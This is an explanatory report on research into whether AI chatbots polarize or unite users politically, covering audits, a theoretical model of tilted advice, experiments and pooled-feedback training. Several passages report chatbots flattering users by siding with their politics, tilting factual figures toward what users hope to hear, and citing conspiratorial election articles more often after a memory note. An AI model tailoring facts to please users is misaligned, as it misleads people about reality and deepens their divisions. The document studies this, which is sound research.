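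Timoneda's preregistered audit found firmer limits on how far AI systems adapt to users' politics. It covered six systems and 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took each user's side, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude stated a position to strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost never to anyone else, though it did not adopt their views. Grok sided with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. But on climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems held the same position with every user. All six went along with the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza, which shows that they can adapt, so their firmness on other topics reflects how developers built them.

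The two audits may conflict less than they seem to. They covered different topics, and *AI Pandering* recorded how confident a chatbot sounded as well as whether it agreed. A chatbot could tell everyone that vaccines are safe but sound less sure with a skeptic. Both audits measured what chatbots say to different users, not what those users come to believe.

Chatbots can also remember their users between conversations. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested whether a one-sentence note in a model's memory would change which sources the model cites. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 midterm elections, each with the same ten search results. When the note said that the user liked a particular publisher, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. A note that the user was a Republican moved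 those sources to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A note that the user was a Democrat had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance, and a note about a houseplant had no detectable effect.

The most worrying result came from a note saying that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. The note raised the share of answers citing an article with a false or conspiratorial claim by 6.3 percentage points on average. Most of the increase came from Claude Opus 5.5, whose share rose from 24 to 54 percent. OpenAI's models never cited those articles. A model may cite an article to rebut it, but the user still gets the link.

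### When tailored advice misleads

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, use a mathematical model to study when such tailoring distorts beliefs. Their AI has more information than the user and is built to weigh both accuracy and the user's satisfaction, so it tilts its advice toward what the user wants to believe. For example, if crime has risen by 2 percent, the AI may report 5 percent to someone who hopes to hear that the mayor has failed. Users who expect the 3-point tilt can subtract it, but those who expect no tilt will take the AI's figure as accurate, and two such users with opposite hopes will move further apart in their beliefs about the facts.

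In Egorov and Sonin's model, even a wary user loses something, because the AI's reports follow the truth less closely than they otherwise would. Political distortion is mildest when people already believe what they would like to believe and worst when their hopes and beliefs differ, contrary to the usual picture of an echo chamber. The people most at risk would be those who want the mayor to have failed but suspect that crime is down, since they have the most to gain from an honest answer but also the strongest wish to hear a different one.

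An experiment suggests that many people discount flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They asked which way each person was leaning, then let some talk to an AI before deciding. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they talked to the AI than if they didn't. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the AI would push people apart.

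A more sycophantic version of the AI made people converge less, but it did not push them measurably further apart than having no AI. People who rarely used AI converged less than regular users, as expected if people learn from experience to discount flattery. The decisions studied were mostly economic, and partisans may be less willing to change their political views. Rathje's agreeable chatbots did make political opinions more extreme, although Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect in that study.

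### The case for convergence

The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, divides media into those that split a population's sense of reality, like the printing press and social media, and those that unite it, like American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the televisions in use at dinnertime were tuned to one of three similar newscasts. Matthews expects AI models to have a uniting effect because they learn from much the same text and, unlike a social media feed, give everyone roughly the same answer until a user supplies context.

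Matthews's main example is Grok, whose owner, Elon Musk, wanted an alternative to "woke" AI. After an immigration agent killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, X users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run him over. Grok replied that she had not, which displeased many conservatives. Matthews says rival models gave similar answers. This fits Renault and colleagues' finding that Grok rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats', even though its users were mostly Republican.

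*Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes the philosopher Dan Williams, who calls AI models "a technocratising force" because they return influence to experts. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) adds that AI companies, unlike social media companies, have an economic incentive to be accurate. A business that pays for an AI to do research or write code needs correct answers, so a developer that taught its model to deny inconvenient facts might lose customers.

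In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* tested whether AI chatbots polarise their users. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, each chatbot discussed 61 survey topics with simulated users. He found that Grok nudged users toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them toward the center-left. On average, all four moved hardliners on both sides away from the extremes, even when the chatbot had information about the user's politics.

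A critique in UnHerd objects that no real person changed their mind in this test. By its account, Burn-Murdoch estimated each user's new opinion with a fixed formula:

new opinion = 0.8 × old opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's position

This formula makes convergence almost certain. Two users at −10 and 10 start 20 points apart. If the chatbot takes a position of 1 with both, they end up 16 points apart, at −7.8 and 8.2. If it repeats each user's opinion, they stay 20 points apart. The gap can grow only if the chatbot takes more extreme positions than the hardliners do. The formula leaves out the possibility that agreement alone makes people more extreme, which is what Rathje found. The test is still useful evidence that chatbots' own positions are more moderate than hardliners'.

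Convergence also depends on owners leaving their models alone, because owners can push models apart without any feedback from users. Brookings recounts that in July 2025 Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk apologized for the "idiotic response", and a new version released the next day named low birth rates instead. Timoneda found that the newer Grok 4.3, unlike Grok 3, did not accommodate liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives.

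Making a chatbot consistently conservative isn't always easy. Grok moved right on one of the two political quizzes Brookings used but came out as an "establishment liberal" on the other. Truth Search, the chatbot on Truth Social, cited conservative outlets and still scored on the left. Arya, from the conservative social network Gab, gave conservative answers to almost every question, but its answers to 42.5 percent of them changed when Brookings asked again.

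### When sameness is the danger

Models from different companies can also make the same questionable choices. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the most popular chatbots all tended to favor certain Danish parties when asked whom to vote for. Before Japan's election in February 2026, researchers gave voter profiles to five models from three companies. According to Stanford APARC, all five overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party for left-leaning profiles, apparently because of the information the models could find online. A voter who distrusted the advice and asked another company's model would probably have received the same advice, and might have taken the agreement as confirmation.

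Exit offers little protection to someone who dislikes an answer that all the models give. *AI's Political Architecture* reports a survey by Hall and his coauthors in which Americans rated Grok the furthest left of the major models released by late summer 2025. A conservative who chose Grok to escape the slant of other models would have found more left-leaning answers there.

The six models Törnberg and Schimmel tested leaned the same way by default and shifted the same way for a conservative asker. So models can be alike across companies while their answers differ across users, and comparing default answers will not show the difference between users.

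Matthews acknowledges that a shared view of reality can be narrow. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses in the South. Smith's view became acceptable on television within a few years, but only because people outside the networks kept pressing it.

The lock-in hypothesis, which Tianyi Alex Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025, describes how such a consensus could become permanent. Models learn beliefs from what people write, people pick up those beliefs from the models, and later models learn from what those people write. This feedback loop is like Törnberg's spiral, but it has one audience instead of several, so it makes views more alike, and a false belief could survive because nobody is left to argue against it.

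AI may also crowd out human sources of correction. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou on Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking program. In the three months after Grok became available on X, requests for notes, notes written and the number of contributors all fell below their earlier trend. That trend is based on only three months of data, and other changes at X may have contributed to the declines.

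### Pooled feedback and the common target

If partisan feedback makes models diverge, a developer can mix the feedback before training. Törnberg and colleagues tried this with copies of a small Qwen model, replacing a growing share of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole survey population.

| Share of feedback pooled | Questions on which the two copies differed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
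| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Both copies in the last row learned from the same population, so that row also roughly shows how much copies diverge by chance. Each row comes from a single run, but the decline is steady and large.

A company can pool feedback from its own users. But if Democrats mostly use one company's model and Republicans another's, pooling feedback from both groups would require rivals to cooperate, and they have reasons to protect their data and please their existing customers. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference data, common tests and independent audits, perhaps with government help, so that companies would not have to exchange raw user data.

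Pooling feedback doesn't prevent a model from tailoring its answers. Even when trained on an evenly balanced pool, Mistral learned to answer Democrats and Republicans differently because the feedback stated each user's party. To prevent this, a developer would also have to limit how the model uses information about its users.

Pooling does not make a model neutral either. If two-thirds of the pooled feedback in the simulation came from left-leaning users, f would be −0.13 for every model, and with the weaker pull toward the center they would all settle at −0.11. A company could weight the pool to match the national population, but Gârbacea warns that a minority might then lose on every contested question. Someone must therefore decide whose preferences define the common target and when a minority's view should prevail. Törnberg and colleagues call for transparent procedures, public participation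 and ways to challenge the outcome. People who lost those arguments would still have to use a model built around other people's preferences or look for another one.
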